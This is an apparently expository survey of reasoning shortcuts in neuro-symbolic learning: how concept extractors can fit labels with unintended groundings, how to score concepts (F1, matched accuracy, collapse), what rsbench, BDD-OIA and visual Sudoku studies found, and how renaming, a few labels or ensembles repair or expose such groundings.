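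Annotated concepts give the symbols their ordinary names but do not ensure that the rules are right. If two true concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, a learned rule can rely on either one. Suppose every red light in the images hangs above a crosswalk. Even if the model recognises both perfectly, it may learn to stop for crosswalks, and it would then stop at crosswalks that have no light. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore also consider training the rules directly on true concept combinations paired with their labels. For the odd-sum task, an engineer could write out the 25 missing entries by hand without collecting any images. That would correct the rules but not ensure that the extractor reads the digits as intended, so a model that learns both the extractor and the rules needs evidence about each.

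## Measuring the concepts of a trained model

The checks so far concern every concept map that could fit the training data. A trained extractor has only one grounding, which an engineer can estimate by comparing the concepts it predicts on test images with annotated ones. Researchers condense this comparison into a few scores, which often rank two models in opposite orders.

Two groundings of the exclusive-or of two bits show how this happens. Both give the right label for all four combinations.

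- The *flipped* grounding reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.
- The *merged* grounding reads 10 as 01 and 11 as 00, and reads the other two combinations correctly. Its first output is always 0 and its second output always equals the exclusive-or, so the extractor has worked out the label by itself and the rule only passes it on.

The table assumes that the four combinations are equally common. Its last two rows show the effect of reusing the concepts in a rule that needs the AND of the two bits.

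| Score | Flipped | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy under the intended names | 0% | 50% |
| Concept accuracy after the best one-to-one matching | 100% | 50% |
| Collapse | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on AND with the original names | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on AND after the matching | 100% | 75% |

### Accuracy under the intended names

For N test inputs, with f(x) the predicted combination, g the true one and y the true label, the two simplest scores are

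label accuracy = (number of inputs with β(f(x)) = y) / N

concept accuracy = (number of inputs with f(x) = g) / N

Label accuracy can be measured without annotated concepts. Low accuracy means that training has failed, but high accuracy on data like the training data doesn't mean that the concepts are right, because every unintended grounding also gets those labels right by definition.

Concept accuracy measures how often the learned concepts exactly match the intended ones. If it is perfect on a test set that covers every combination, the grounding is the intended one. As with concept risk, a lower value need not mean a worse grounding. Even a value far below chance can show that the extractor tells the images apart. Guessing among ten digits would be right about one time in ten, so an extractor that is right one time in a thousand must distinguish the images well enough to avoid the correct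 digit almost every time.

Accuracy also depends on whether the researcher counts whole combinations or individual bits. The three-bit grounding that swaps 011 with 101, for example, gets 75% of the combinations right but 83% of the bits.

Most papers report F1 instead of plain accuracy because many concepts are rare. For one concept value, F1 is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the images that the extractor correctly gave this value, FP those that it wrongly gave the value, and FN those that it should have given the value but did not. If stop signs appear in two images out of a hundred, an extractor that never reports one is 98% accurate on that concept, but its F1 for "stop sign present" is 0. Papers usually average F1 over all values, which gives rare ones the same weight as common ones.

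These scores are only as reliable as the annotations behind them. Marconato and colleagues found many images in the BDD-OIA driving data where the label allowed a left turn but annotators had marked the concepts needed for it as absent. An extractor that detected those concepts correctly would be marked wrong.

### Accuracy after matching

When a model learns its own rules, its symbols have no intended names, so researchers first have to match them to the true concepts. The score is

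matched accuracy = the largest value, over all one-to-one renamings r, of (number of inputs with r(f(x)) = g) / N

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best renaming without trying them all. In their 2025 study of learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues use it to pair predicted concepts with true ones so that their correlation is highest, and then compute F1.

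Matched accuracy is a test for lost information, but the result depends on which renamings r the researcher allows. The grounding that swaps 011 with 101 scores 100% if r may rename whole combinations of bits, but gets only 83% of bits right if r may only reorder the bits and flip them individually.

If researchers choose the renaming on the same test images that they then score, the measured accuracy is biased upward. For example, suppose an extractor ignores the image and reports a single bit by tossing a coin. With four annotated test images, the better of the two namings scores 50% when the coin is right twice, 75% when it is right once or three times, and 100% when it is always right or always wrong, for an average of 69%. With 100 images the average falls to 54%. The bias shrinks as the test set grows, but it is larger when there are more symbols, because more renamings might fit the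 annotations by luck. Choosing the renaming on one set of annotated images and scoring it on another removes the bias, and the coin-tossing extractor then averages 50%.

A second problem, which a larger test set does not fix, is that a matched score measures the extractor together with the renaming. It is therefore the wrong score for a system that uses the extractor without the renaming. In the table, the flipped grounding scores 100% after matching and the merged one 50%. If an engineer connects each extractor directly to the AND rule, however, the merged one gives the right answer for three of the four input combinations and the flipped one for only two. For a deployed rule that uses the original names, the relevant figure is the rule's accuracy, or the concept accuracy under those names if nobody has written the rule yet.

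### The confusion matrix and collapse

A *confusion matrix* has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value. Each entry is the share of images with the row's true value that the extractor assigned to the column's value. This is the matrix for the merged grounding:

| True combination | Read as 00 | Read as 01 | Read as 10 | Read as 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
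| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other concept scores follow from it. When the combinations are equally common, concept accuracy is the average of the diagonal, here 2/4. Matched accuracy is the largest total that anyone can get by choosing one cell in each row and column, divided by four. This is also 2/4, since two columns are empty. *Collapse*, as Bortolotti and colleagues define it in rsbench, their 2024 benchmark suite, is

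collapse = 1 − p/m

where p is the number of columns with an entry above zero and m is the number of values. Here it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

If an extractor treats all images of a combination alike, the matrix is its concept map. An engineer can then apply the check for a later rule without collecting more images. The last row alone shows that AND will fail, because the extractor maps 11 to 00.

The confusion matrix covers only combinations in the test set, and it quickly becomes too large to fill as the number of concepts grows. BDD-OIA has 21 true-or-false concepts, which allow 2,097,152 combinations, but only 4,572 test images. Researchers therefore often draw a separate matrix for each concept, but this hides errors that depend on several concepts at once. For the grounding that swaps 011 with 101, the separate matrices show the first and second bits each wrong a quarter of the time. That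 looks like ordinary noise, although the swap is consistent and loses no information.

Collapse ignores names, so it is 0 for the flipped grounding. It also has three weaknesses.

- A single stray prediction counts as a value in use. If the merged extractor misread one image in ten thousand as 10 and another as 11, its collapse would fall from 0.5 to 0. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect a similar effect in ordinary neural networks, whose concepts they extract with a separate probing method that adds noise.
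- The test set may lack some combinations. If it contains no 11, a perfect extractor uses three columns out of four and appears to have a collapse of 0.25, unless the analyst reduces m to 3. This is one reason why rsbench supplies its own calculation for each task.
- Collapse does not measure harm. A grounding that merges only 01 with 10 has a collapse of 0.25 and gets AND right every time, while the flipped grounding has none and gets AND wrong half the time.

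### Disagreement among models with the same label accuracy

An engineer without annotations can train several models from different random starting points, keep those with the same label accuracy, and compare their concepts:

disagreement = the average, over all pairs of models a and b, of (number of inputs with f_a(x) ≠ f_b(x)) / N

When two models disagree about an image, at most one of them is right. Their error rates under the intended names therefore add up to at least the rate at which they disagree, so frequent disagreement proves that some of the concepts are wrong.

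Low disagreement between models does not show that their concepts are correct, because the models can share a mistake. For example, the flipped and merged groundings disagree on 00 and 01 but agree on 10 and 11, which both groundings misread. Networks that favour simple solutions may well reach the same wrong grounding in every run.

Disagreement also fails to separate renaming from collapse. The intended and flipped groundings disagree about every image, though one renaming would reconcile them. Matching the models to each other before comparing them would leave mostly the differences that renaming cannot remove. The flipped grounding would then agree completely with the intended one, while the merged grounding would still disagree with it on half the images. (Ensembles and diffusion models, which Marconato and colleagues list in their overview as ways to make a model aware of its shortcuts,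 aim to express this uncertainty within a single system.)

### Labels, concepts and new situations side by side

The next table collects results from four studies. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over several training runs. They are F1 scores, except in the last three rows, which give accuracy. A dash marks a score that the study's main results do not include. The last column gives label accuracy on combinations missing from training or, for the rendered traffic scenes, under changed rules.

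| Study and task | Model | Labels | Concepts | New combinations or rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues: digit sums, 16 of 100 pairs | DeepProbLog | 0.85 | 0.00 | – |
| Same task | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.98 | 0.00 | – |
| Same study: driving photographs | DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.39 | – |
| Bortolotti and colleagues: rendered traffic scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
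| Same task | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Same task | Concept bottleneck, some concepts annotated | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Same task | Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Same task | Network built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Bortolotti and colleagues: is the sum odd, with learned rules | Concept bottleneck, no annotations | 0.99 | – | 0.01 |
| Same task | Concept bottleneck, all digits annotated | 0.97 | – | 0.40 |
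| *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*: digit sums, mixed pairs missing | Soft grounding, no annotations | – | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Same task | Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method | – | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Same task | Soft-PNet | – | 0.96 | 0.93 |

None of these studies separates harmless groundings from harmful ones. That would require working out what each trained model's concepts mean and testing that grounding on a list of later uses. The studies instead report averages over runs, and none reports accuracy, collapse and performance on new rules together for the same models. Some of the averages are precise enough to show which grounding the models learned.

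### Digit sums and driving photographs in 2023

Marconato and colleagues first classified trained models by whether they had learned a shortcut. They trained models on digit addition, with all pairs of digits present and one network reading both digits together, and kept the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Of these, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models had learned a shortcut. This classification does not show how many of them had only swapped the order of the digits.

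For the harder task in the table, they trained on eight pairs of even digits and eight pairs of odd digits, with one network classifying each digit separately. The even and odd digits can then exchange meanings. For example, a model may classify 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, since both pairs add to 12. Concept F1 was at most 0.003 for all three systems, far below chance.

Adding some annotated concepts and a penalty that encourages the model to use all ten digits raised the concept F1 of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.003 to 0.986, while the label F1 went from 0.981 to 0.982. With the same additions, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 0.88, but Semantic Loss reached only 0.42.

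A smaller experiment used three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), with each pair's sum or product as its label. In this experiment, one can list every reader that fits the labels.

| Labels | Readers that fit | Concept F1 in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 2: the intended one, and one that reads 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 0, 1, 4 | 0.00 for all three systems |
| Products only | 20: 1 and 3 may be exchanged, and 2 may be read as anything | 0.38, 0.76 and 0.78 |
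| Both | 1: the intended one | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The second reader of sums gets every digit wrong, which would give the score of zero seen in the experiment. Semantic Loss had a label F1 of 0.995 on this task, so its ten runs probably all learned that reader. If so, disagreement among them would have been close to zero even though every concept was wrong. The reader also does badly on new combinations, getting only 2 + 3 right among the seven other pairs that these four digits form, including doubles.

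When the labels are products, they don't constrain how a system reads a 2, because anything times 0 is 0. Two of the systems scored just above 0.75, which fits reading three of the four digits correctly. The paper reports that both systems always misread one particular digit, and by this reasoning it must be the 2. Their concepts score fairly well on average, but any rule that depends on recognizing a 2 would fail.

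On the BDD-OIA photographs, concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.39 to 0.61 and lowered its label F1 from 0.71 to 0.68. Someone choosing between the two models by label score alone would pick the one with the worse concepts. The study did not test either model under a changed traffic rule, such as one for ambulances, so its results don't show how much the better concepts would help there.

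### Changed traffic rules in rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench partly to fill this gap. BDD-OIA consists of real photographs, so researchers cannot generate the scenes it lacks. The rsbench suite adds rendered 3D traffic scenes with the same concepts and, by default, the same rules, and researchers can choose which combinations of concepts appear. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model under the ordinary rules, then tested them under rules for an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights.

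Every model did worse under the new rules, but concept F1 did not predict by how much. The network built on CLIP, a pretrained model that links images to text, had the lowest concept F1 and the highest score under the new rules. The concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then derives the label from them with a learned layer, had about 700 annotated examples. It had the highest concept F1 but the lowest score under the new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor labels to the simple final layer, which cannot express the traffic rules.

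The comparison with an ordinary network is limited because that network has no rule layer to replace. Its score under the new rules presumably reflects how often the old answer is still right, and its concept score depends on the probing method. Of the two neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the one with slightly worse concepts did better under the new rules, but the gap of 0.10 is not large next to standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.06. Their collapse was 0.86 and 0.81, so both had lost most of the distinctions between combinations, and renaming the concepts could not have restored them.

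Two other tasks show what collapse adds to a concept score. On the digit sums with only even or only odd pairs, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.06 and a collapse of 0.61, which means it used about four of the ten digits, so its errors were not just swapped names. In the other task, Kand-Logic, a model must decide whether images of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both had poor concepts there, with F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.35, but their collapse was 0.69 and 0.00. Logic Tensor Networks still used every value, so renaming might have helped. A matched score would have shown how much, but the study gives none for this task.

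The suite can also count the shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a model. For three bits with every combination in the data, Bortolotti and colleagues report 6 for AND and 24 for exclusive-or. There are 6 ways to reorder three bits, and 24 ways to reorder them and flip an even number of them, so both counts include the intended reading. All the other readings are one-to-one, so renaming the concepts could repair them. Exclusive-or allows more renamings than AND, but neither task would cause this kind of extractor to lose information.

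### Models that learn their rules

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) add a score for learned rules. They feed the true concepts, reordered to match the model's symbols, into the learned rules and compute the F1 of the resulting labels. This separates errors in the rules from errors in the extractor.

In one experiment, five systems that learn their own rules were trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, with every pair in the training data. Two of them, Deep Symbolic Learning and a version of DeepProbLog with learned rules, had a matched concept F1 of 0.07 and a collapse of 0.80. An extractor that only distinguishes odd digits from even ones would get the same scores. It uses two of ten symbols, so its collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. Matching can pair each symbol with only one digit. That digit gets an F1 of 1/3, because four in five of the images assigned to the symbol show other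 digits, and the other eight digits get 0. The average over ten digits is 0.067.

The concepts that look worst in the study are harmless for the task and for any other rule that depends only on whether each digit is odd. The learned rules scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. This fits a model that uses only two symbols, because it trains only four of the 100 entries in its rule table and the true digits mostly lead to the other 96.

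A third system, the Self-explainable Neural Network, had a collapse of only 0.01 and a matched concept F1 of 0.49. It used all ten symbols, but no one-to-one renaming could have made them correspond to the ten digits. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered versions of an image alike, similarly reduced collapse in the models but did not improve their concepts or rules.

When the training data left out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, label F1 on those pairs stayed at 0.01 even if the researchers trained the rules directly on true digits and their labels. Annotating every digit raised it to 0.40, and doing both raised it to 0.97. All four versions of the model scored at least 0.97 on pairs like those in training, so ordinary test data would not have shown which of them could handle the missing pairs.

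### Concepts reused from task to task

Continual learning trains one model on a series of tasks and retests it on the earlier ones. The main danger is that the model forgets old tasks while learning new ones. Marconato and colleagues recount that an earlier paper from the same group introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in this setting. That paper's remedy combined annotated concepts with rehearsal, in which the model keeps practising the concepts it has already learned.

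A model may need both. For example, suppose the first task contains 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, and the second adds 1 + 2 = 3.

| After the first task | Labels, first task | Concepts | Labels, second task, before training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 0, 1, 2 correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads 0, 1, 2 as 1, 0, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second model has to change how it reads the digits to learn the new sum. If it keeps reading 1 as 0 and starts reading 2 as 3, it gets the new sum right, but 0 + 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4, so it has forgotten part of the first task. Rehearsing its old concepts would make things worse, because 1 + 2 can never be 3 with those readings. Rehearsing the old images with their labels would work here, since only the intended reading fits all three sums. Annotating a single image of a 0 during the first task would also work, because reading 0 correctly determines the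 other two digits. The model would then get the second task right before training on it.

Continual learning offers an indirect way to measure concepts. If an extractor fails on a new task that uses only familiar concepts and correct rules, its grounding is wrong. But an extractor that confuses concepts can still succeed if the new task happens to treat those concepts alike.

### One labelled image per concept

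The most recent of the four studies, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, compares methods that use annotated concepts with one that does not. Soft grounding uses none. It searches among the concept combinations that fit each label and chooses between them using the network's predictions. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method and the paper's new method, Soft-PNet, both start from one labelled image per concept and classify other images by their similarity to these examples.

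The models trained on pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, and the test contained only mixed pairs. Soft grounding got 27% of the digits and 5% of the sums right. Always answering 9 would be right for a fifth of the mixed pairs if they are equally common, although the paper describes the 5% as non-trivial. Soft-PNet got 96% of the digits and 93% of the sums right.

For the two methods with labelled images, sum accuracy is close to the square of digit accuracy, which is the chance of reading both digits correctly (0.96² is 0.92, and 0.85² is 0.72, against a measured 0.74). Misread digits therefore rarely add up to the correct sum on these unseen pairs, so label accuracy on new combinations was a reasonable test of the concepts that needed no concept annotations.

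This does not carry over to the study's second task, which asks whether a four-by-four Sudoku board is valid. Soft grounding read 32% of the digits correctly and classified 76% of the boards correctly. The paper treats such a gap between concept and label accuracy as its main sign of a shortcut, but a consistent relabelling of the digits can produce one and is harmless for this question. A relabelling chosen at random reads on average one digit in four correctly (one in nine on a full-sized board), and the digit scores are close to that. Some of the models must also have had other faults, since a consistent relabelling would classify every board correctly.

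Without its labelled images, Soft-PNet read 90% of the digits correctly but classified only 60% of the boards correctly. Soft grounding classified more boards correctly despite reading only 32% of the digits correctly. This is because each row of a valid board contains all four digits, so misreading a single cell creates a repeat and makes the board look invalid. If errors are independent, a model with 90% digit accuracy would read all 16 cells of a board correctly less than a fifth of the time. A consistent relabelling gets most of the digits' names wrong but creates no repeats. Matched accuracy would distinguish these two kinds of error, but the study reports accuracy only under the intended names.

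## Repairing a grounding by renaming its concepts

A Sudoku reader that uses "7" for 3 and "3" for 7 tells the digits apart perfectly, and only its names are wrong. An engineer can correct the names without further training by annotating a few images and working out which digit each symbol stands for. Marconato and colleagues call this a natural workaround that some researchers have used. They doubt it will often succeed, because training is unlikely to produce by chance an extractor whose only fault is its names.

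### Which groundings renaming can repair

Renaming repairs a grounding for every later use if the concept map is one-to-one and each learned concept corresponds to a single true concept. Bortolotti and colleagues require both conditions for concepts in their definition of intended semantics. They point out that the Hungarian algorithm recovers the correspondence exactly when both conditions hold, and that the correspondence can otherwise be arbitrarily hard to find.

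Matching concepts one at a time requires few annotations. Suppose a model has 21 true-or-false concepts, as in BDD-OIA, in an unknown order and with any of them possibly inverted. Six fully annotated images can be enough if no two concepts have the same or exactly opposite values across the six. Counting opposite patterns as one, six images allow 32 patterns, while five allow only 16. If the extractor instead scrambles whole combinations, like the three-bit reader that swaps 011 with 101, the engineer needs a table of whole combinations, which could have more than two million rows for 21 concepts.

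Renaming cannot repair a collapse, in which the concept map α sends two different true combinations g and g′ to the same prediction. Any renaming r then gives r(α(g)) = r(α(g′)). More annotations can reveal the collapse, but an engineer who needs to distinguish g from g′ has to retrain the extractor.

She may not need it. For a later use u, she wants a renaming r such that

u(r(α(g))) = u(g), for every combination g that will occur.

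Such an r exists exactly when u gives the same result for any two combinations that α merges. If u gives different results for two merged combinations, no r works, because it receives the same input for both. Otherwise, r can send each prediction to any one of the true combinations that α maps to it.

One of the 16 groundings for the exclusive-or of two bits maps 00 to 11, 11 to 00, and both 01 and 10 to 01. It gives the wrong AND for 00 and 11. Swapping the names 00 and 11 makes AND correct for all four inputs, but no renaming can recover which bit was on in the mixed cases, because 01 and 10 share a name. Renaming cannot repair the traffic model that labels every reason to stop "red light" for use with the ambulance rule, because that rule treats a lone pedestrian and a lone red light differently and the model gives them the same label.

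### The procedure

1. Sort unlabelled images by the symbol that the extractor gives them, and annotate a few images from each group.
2. Count how often each symbol goes with each true value. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one naming with the most agreement.
3. Test that naming on annotated images that played no part in choosing it.
4. Rename the extractor's outputs, or rewrite the later rules to use the old names.

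Grouping the images by the extractor's symbols first saves annotations. If an engineer draws images of nine equally common digits at random, she needs about 16 on average to see eight different digits. If the extractor separates the digits, she can take one image from each of eight groups. But one image per group cannot reveal a collapse, because if a symbol covers both 3 and 8, she would see only one of them.

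The test in step 3 guards against this. If the renamed extractor reads 59 randomly chosen images correctly, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5% on images of that kind. She can also check the names without annotating anything, by running the renamed extractor on the training images. If the training rule then gives wrong labels, the naming is wrong. For example, if the rule is exclusive-or, inverting only one bit would reverse every label.

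In step 4, changing the outputs from c to r(c) gives the same results as changing each later rule from u(c) to u(r(c)). Renaming the outputs is usually safer because it also corrects the explanations that people read. But if the model learned its own rules, they use the old names, and the engineer must rewrite them so that they first undo the renaming.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose that the extractor makes no random errors and that its grounding is one of the symmetries of the training rule. Repairing an extractor that may have flipped every bit takes one annotated bit. If it reads an image of a 0 as 1, it has flipped every bit. Repairing a Sudoku extractor takes annotated examples of eight different digits, because with seven it might still have swapped the other two. The ninth digit follows by elimination.

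For any group of symmetries, including those in both cases above, the number of labels needed is the size of the group's smallest base. A *group* of symmetries contains the identity, the inverse of each of its symmetries, and the combination of any two. A *base* is a set of points such that only the identity leaves all of them in place. Annotating one example of each point in a base identifies the grounding. If two symmetries σ and τ agree on every point of the base, then applying σ and undoing τ leaves all those points in place, so this combination is the identity and σ = τ. If the annotated points do not form a base, some symmetry other than the identity leaves them all in place, and the annotations cannot rule it out.

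| Task | One-to-one maps that fit | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, each bit read separately | 2 | 1 |
| Three values in circular order | 3 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or, both bits read together | 4 | 2 |
| Stopping rule, whole scenes | 6 | 2 |
| Is the sum of two digits odd? One reader for each digit | 28,800 | 8 |
| Sudoku validity, one reader for each cell | 362,880 | 8 |

The last two rows need the same number of labels, although their counts differ by a factor of more than twelve. In the odd-sum task, the reader may permute the five even digits among themselves, do the same with the five odd digits, and exchange the two groups. Eight labels, four from each group, are enough to determine which of these changes it has made. This assumes that the reader has not merged any digits. If it might have, the engineer needs all ten labels to learn how it reads them, and she may then find that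 renaming cannot fix it.

Real extractors misread some images, so one labeled example of each value is not always enough. Suppose an extractor that normally swaps 0 and 1 reads one image in ten correctly, at random. With a single label, the chance of missing the swap is 10%, and a majority vote over five labels reduces it to less than 1%. For nine digits, suppose that one in ten images under each symbol shows a different digit. A majority vote over nine labeled images per symbol, 81 in total, keeps the chance of any wrong name below 1%.

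This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the reader swaps two digits only in certain styles of handwriting, annotations from other styles will agree with each other and still mislead the engineer. Marconato and colleagues cite Fokkema and colleagues (2025) for renaming after training, and recommend a penalty against collapse during training so that renaming can succeed later.

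### Four outputs and two sums

Takemura and colleagues study how many labels are needed to identify the intended mapping. The table lists the eight one-to-one mappings that satisfy the rules of their four-output example, n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3.

| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | Fits the label n1 = 1? | Also fits n0 = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
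| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | – |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no | – |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | – |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | – |

The label n1 = 1 leaves two possible mappings, and adding the label n0 = 0 identifies the correct one. If different outputs may share a value, 16 mappings fit before any labels are used, but the same two labels still leave only one.

The choice of labels matters as much as their number. Labelling n1 and n2 still leaves two mappings, because the second sum already determines n2 once n1 is known. The values 0 and 1 form a base for the symmetries, while 1 and 2 do not.

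Takemura and colleagues prove general bounds for one-to-one mappings. If k + 1 mappings fit and there are r values, any strategy needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, because each answer has at most r possibilities. Labelling every output on which the mappings disagree is always enough. Here the lower and upper bounds are two and four, and two labels suffice. For the Sudoku relabellings the bounds are six and nine, and the true number is eight. Reaching the lower bound requires each answer to divide the remaining mappings evenly, which the later answers in Sudoku cannot do.

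They also propose always labeling the output that has the most possible values among the remaining mappings. After n0 = 0, for example, n3 has one possible value while n1 and n2 have two each, so the next label goes to n1 or n2. This strategy needs a list of the remaining mappings, which an engineer may have to approximate for large tasks.

In the experiments, a repair program added labels until only the intended mapping remained, allowing outputs to share values. Three of the four digit tasks needed one label, and the fourth needed two. On BDD-OIA the program used 21 labels, one for each output, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. The study represented the driving rules with only a few synthetic examples, and the full data might have required fewer labels.

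The paper also reports that the program failed even after 100 rounds on the rendered driving scenes, which have 21 outputs, and on CLE4EVR, which has eight. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the program, in which each round labels an output that no earlier round has labelled. The program should therefore finish after at most 21 labels on the driving scenes and eight on CLE4EVR. The failures may be due more to the implementation than to the tasks.

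### What happened with visual Sudoku

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. From 9,000 Sudoku puzzles given as symbols, it learned to complete new ones with 98.3% accuracy. In a harder version, a separate network read the cells from images of handwritten digits, and accuracy on new puzzles was 63.2%. The result seemed to show that one system could learn to read the digits and solve the puzzles together, without anyone labeling the images.

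Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training data contained labels for the digit images. The training target was the completed grid, which includes the digits already printed in the puzzle, so the digit network could learn from it what each image showed. When Chang and colleagues removed these labels, test accuracy fell to 0%.

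Topan and colleagues (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system by grouping the digit images before naming the groups. They sorted the images into clusters with InfoGAN, a generative network that finds categories without labels. They then trained the system to learn a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that assigns each cluster to one digit.

Topan and colleagues rename the clusters using the answers to the empty cells instead of annotated images. If eight clusters appear in a row and the answer for its empty cell is 7, the missing cluster must be the 7s. They report accuracy comparable to that of the original SATNet with its leaked labels, and claim to have solved the symbol grounding problem for visual Sudoku.

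That claim has not held up on harder puzzles. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that the repaired SATNet solved none of the boards in a more difficult visual Sudoku set. The paper's own model, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, solved 93.5% of the boards in SATNet's original set. The repaired system's failure could have come from clusters that mix digits, wrong names for good clusters or badly learned rules, and the result does not show which.

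### A second task or a labelled example

The Sudoku answers could be used to name the clusters because they were labels for a task that depends on the names. Labels from a second task can also be used to name clusters. The two earlier training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, leave 60 possible readers. The table shows how many remain after adding other evidence about the same two pairs.

| Added evidence | Readers that remain |
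|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| The products, 20 and 6 | 4 |
| The products and the comparison | 1 |
| An annotated image of a 5 | 6 |
| Annotated images of a 5 and a 3 | 1 |

The products still allow a reader to exchange 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, but the comparison rules out both exchanges. Here, two annotated digits have the same effect as two extra tasks.

An engineer can use a second task to choose a renaming without retraining the extractor. If a bit reader may have swapped 0 and 1 throughout, she can compute the AND of one scene under both namings and compare the results with the known answer. A scene that shows 11 identifies the correct naming, because a flipped reader reports 00 and gives an AND of 0 instead of 1. A scene that shows 01 does not help, because its AND is 0 under both namings.

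In killer Sudoku, the totals of seven two-cell cages can be enough to identify the digit each of the nine symbols stands for. A cage with a total of 3 must contain 1 and 2, and one with a total of 4 must contain 1 and 3. The symbol in both cages is therefore 1, and the other symbols in them are 2 and 3 respectively. Five more cages that pair the symbol for 1 with other symbols, with totals from 5 to 9, identify 4 to 8, and the remaining symbol is 9.

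Unlike renaming, retraining on both tasks can separate concepts that the extractor has merged. Labelled prototypes, the example images with which some methods compare new ones, can do this too because they guide the extractor during training. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled image per concept reduces the number of unintended groundings as much as annotating every concept. The proof assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters in the network's representation.

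The assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits. With only one labelled image of each of the four digits, Soft-PNet, the method in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, read 99% of digits and classified 90% of boards correctly on the four-by-four Sudoku task. Renaming would need only three labels, but it would work only if the extractor had already learned to separate the digits.

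Driving photographs are harder, because a pedestrian and a traffic light can appear in the same image against a busy background. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, no method tested on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and concept annotation, prevented all unintended groundings.

### When nobody can supply labels

Without concept labels or a second task, there is no basis for choosing among the remaining groundings, but the model can still represent the ambiguity. For example, if the rules allow pedestrians and red lights to be exchanged, the extractor should give each reading a probability of one half, while remaining confident about concepts that the rules do determine, such as green lights.

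BEARS, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble of extractors, usually five to ten, to predict the labels correctly, with a penalty that pushes them towards different groundings. It then averages their concept predictions. Where the labels determine a concept, the extractors have to agree, so the average stays confident. Elsewhere they can disagree, which makes the average uncertain.

A single extractor that treats concepts as independent usually cannot represent this uncertainty. The exclusive-or of two bits was one example. Marconato and colleagues report that van Krieken and colleagues (2025) proved a similar limit for most rules. BEARS avoids this limit by averaging the predictions of several extractors. If one extractor puts all its probability on 01 and another puts all of its probability on 10, the average gives each a probability of one half and gives 00 and 11 zero, even though each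 extractor treats the bits as independent.

NeSyDM, a later method, uses a single diffusion model that fills in hidden concepts step by step. It can choose the first bit at random and then choose the second to match.

*Orbit-averaging*, from *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, averages the output of one ordinary extractor over all the symmetries of the rules and needs no additional training. The paper compared these methods on images of the digits 0 to 5. The labels identified 0 but did not distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. The table gives the *calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the digits that the labels cannot distinguish.

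| Method | Extractors | Total passes over the training data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extractor | 1 | 4 | 0.588 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 0.102 |
| Training towards an even split | 1 | 4 | 0.054 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 4 | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, longer training | 1 | 40 | 0.021 |
| Orbit-averaging | 1 | 4 | 0.013 |

All of these models predicted at least 99% of the labels correctly, so label accuracy did not reveal the ordinary extractor's overconfidence. A more aggressive setting of BEARS got only 68% of the labels right. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours orbit-averaging, because the researchers gave it the exact symmetries of the task, whereas BEARS and NeSyDM had to find the alternatives through training. Orbit-averaging also covers only symmetries, so it would miss a grounding that fits the data by coincidence or through a collapse.

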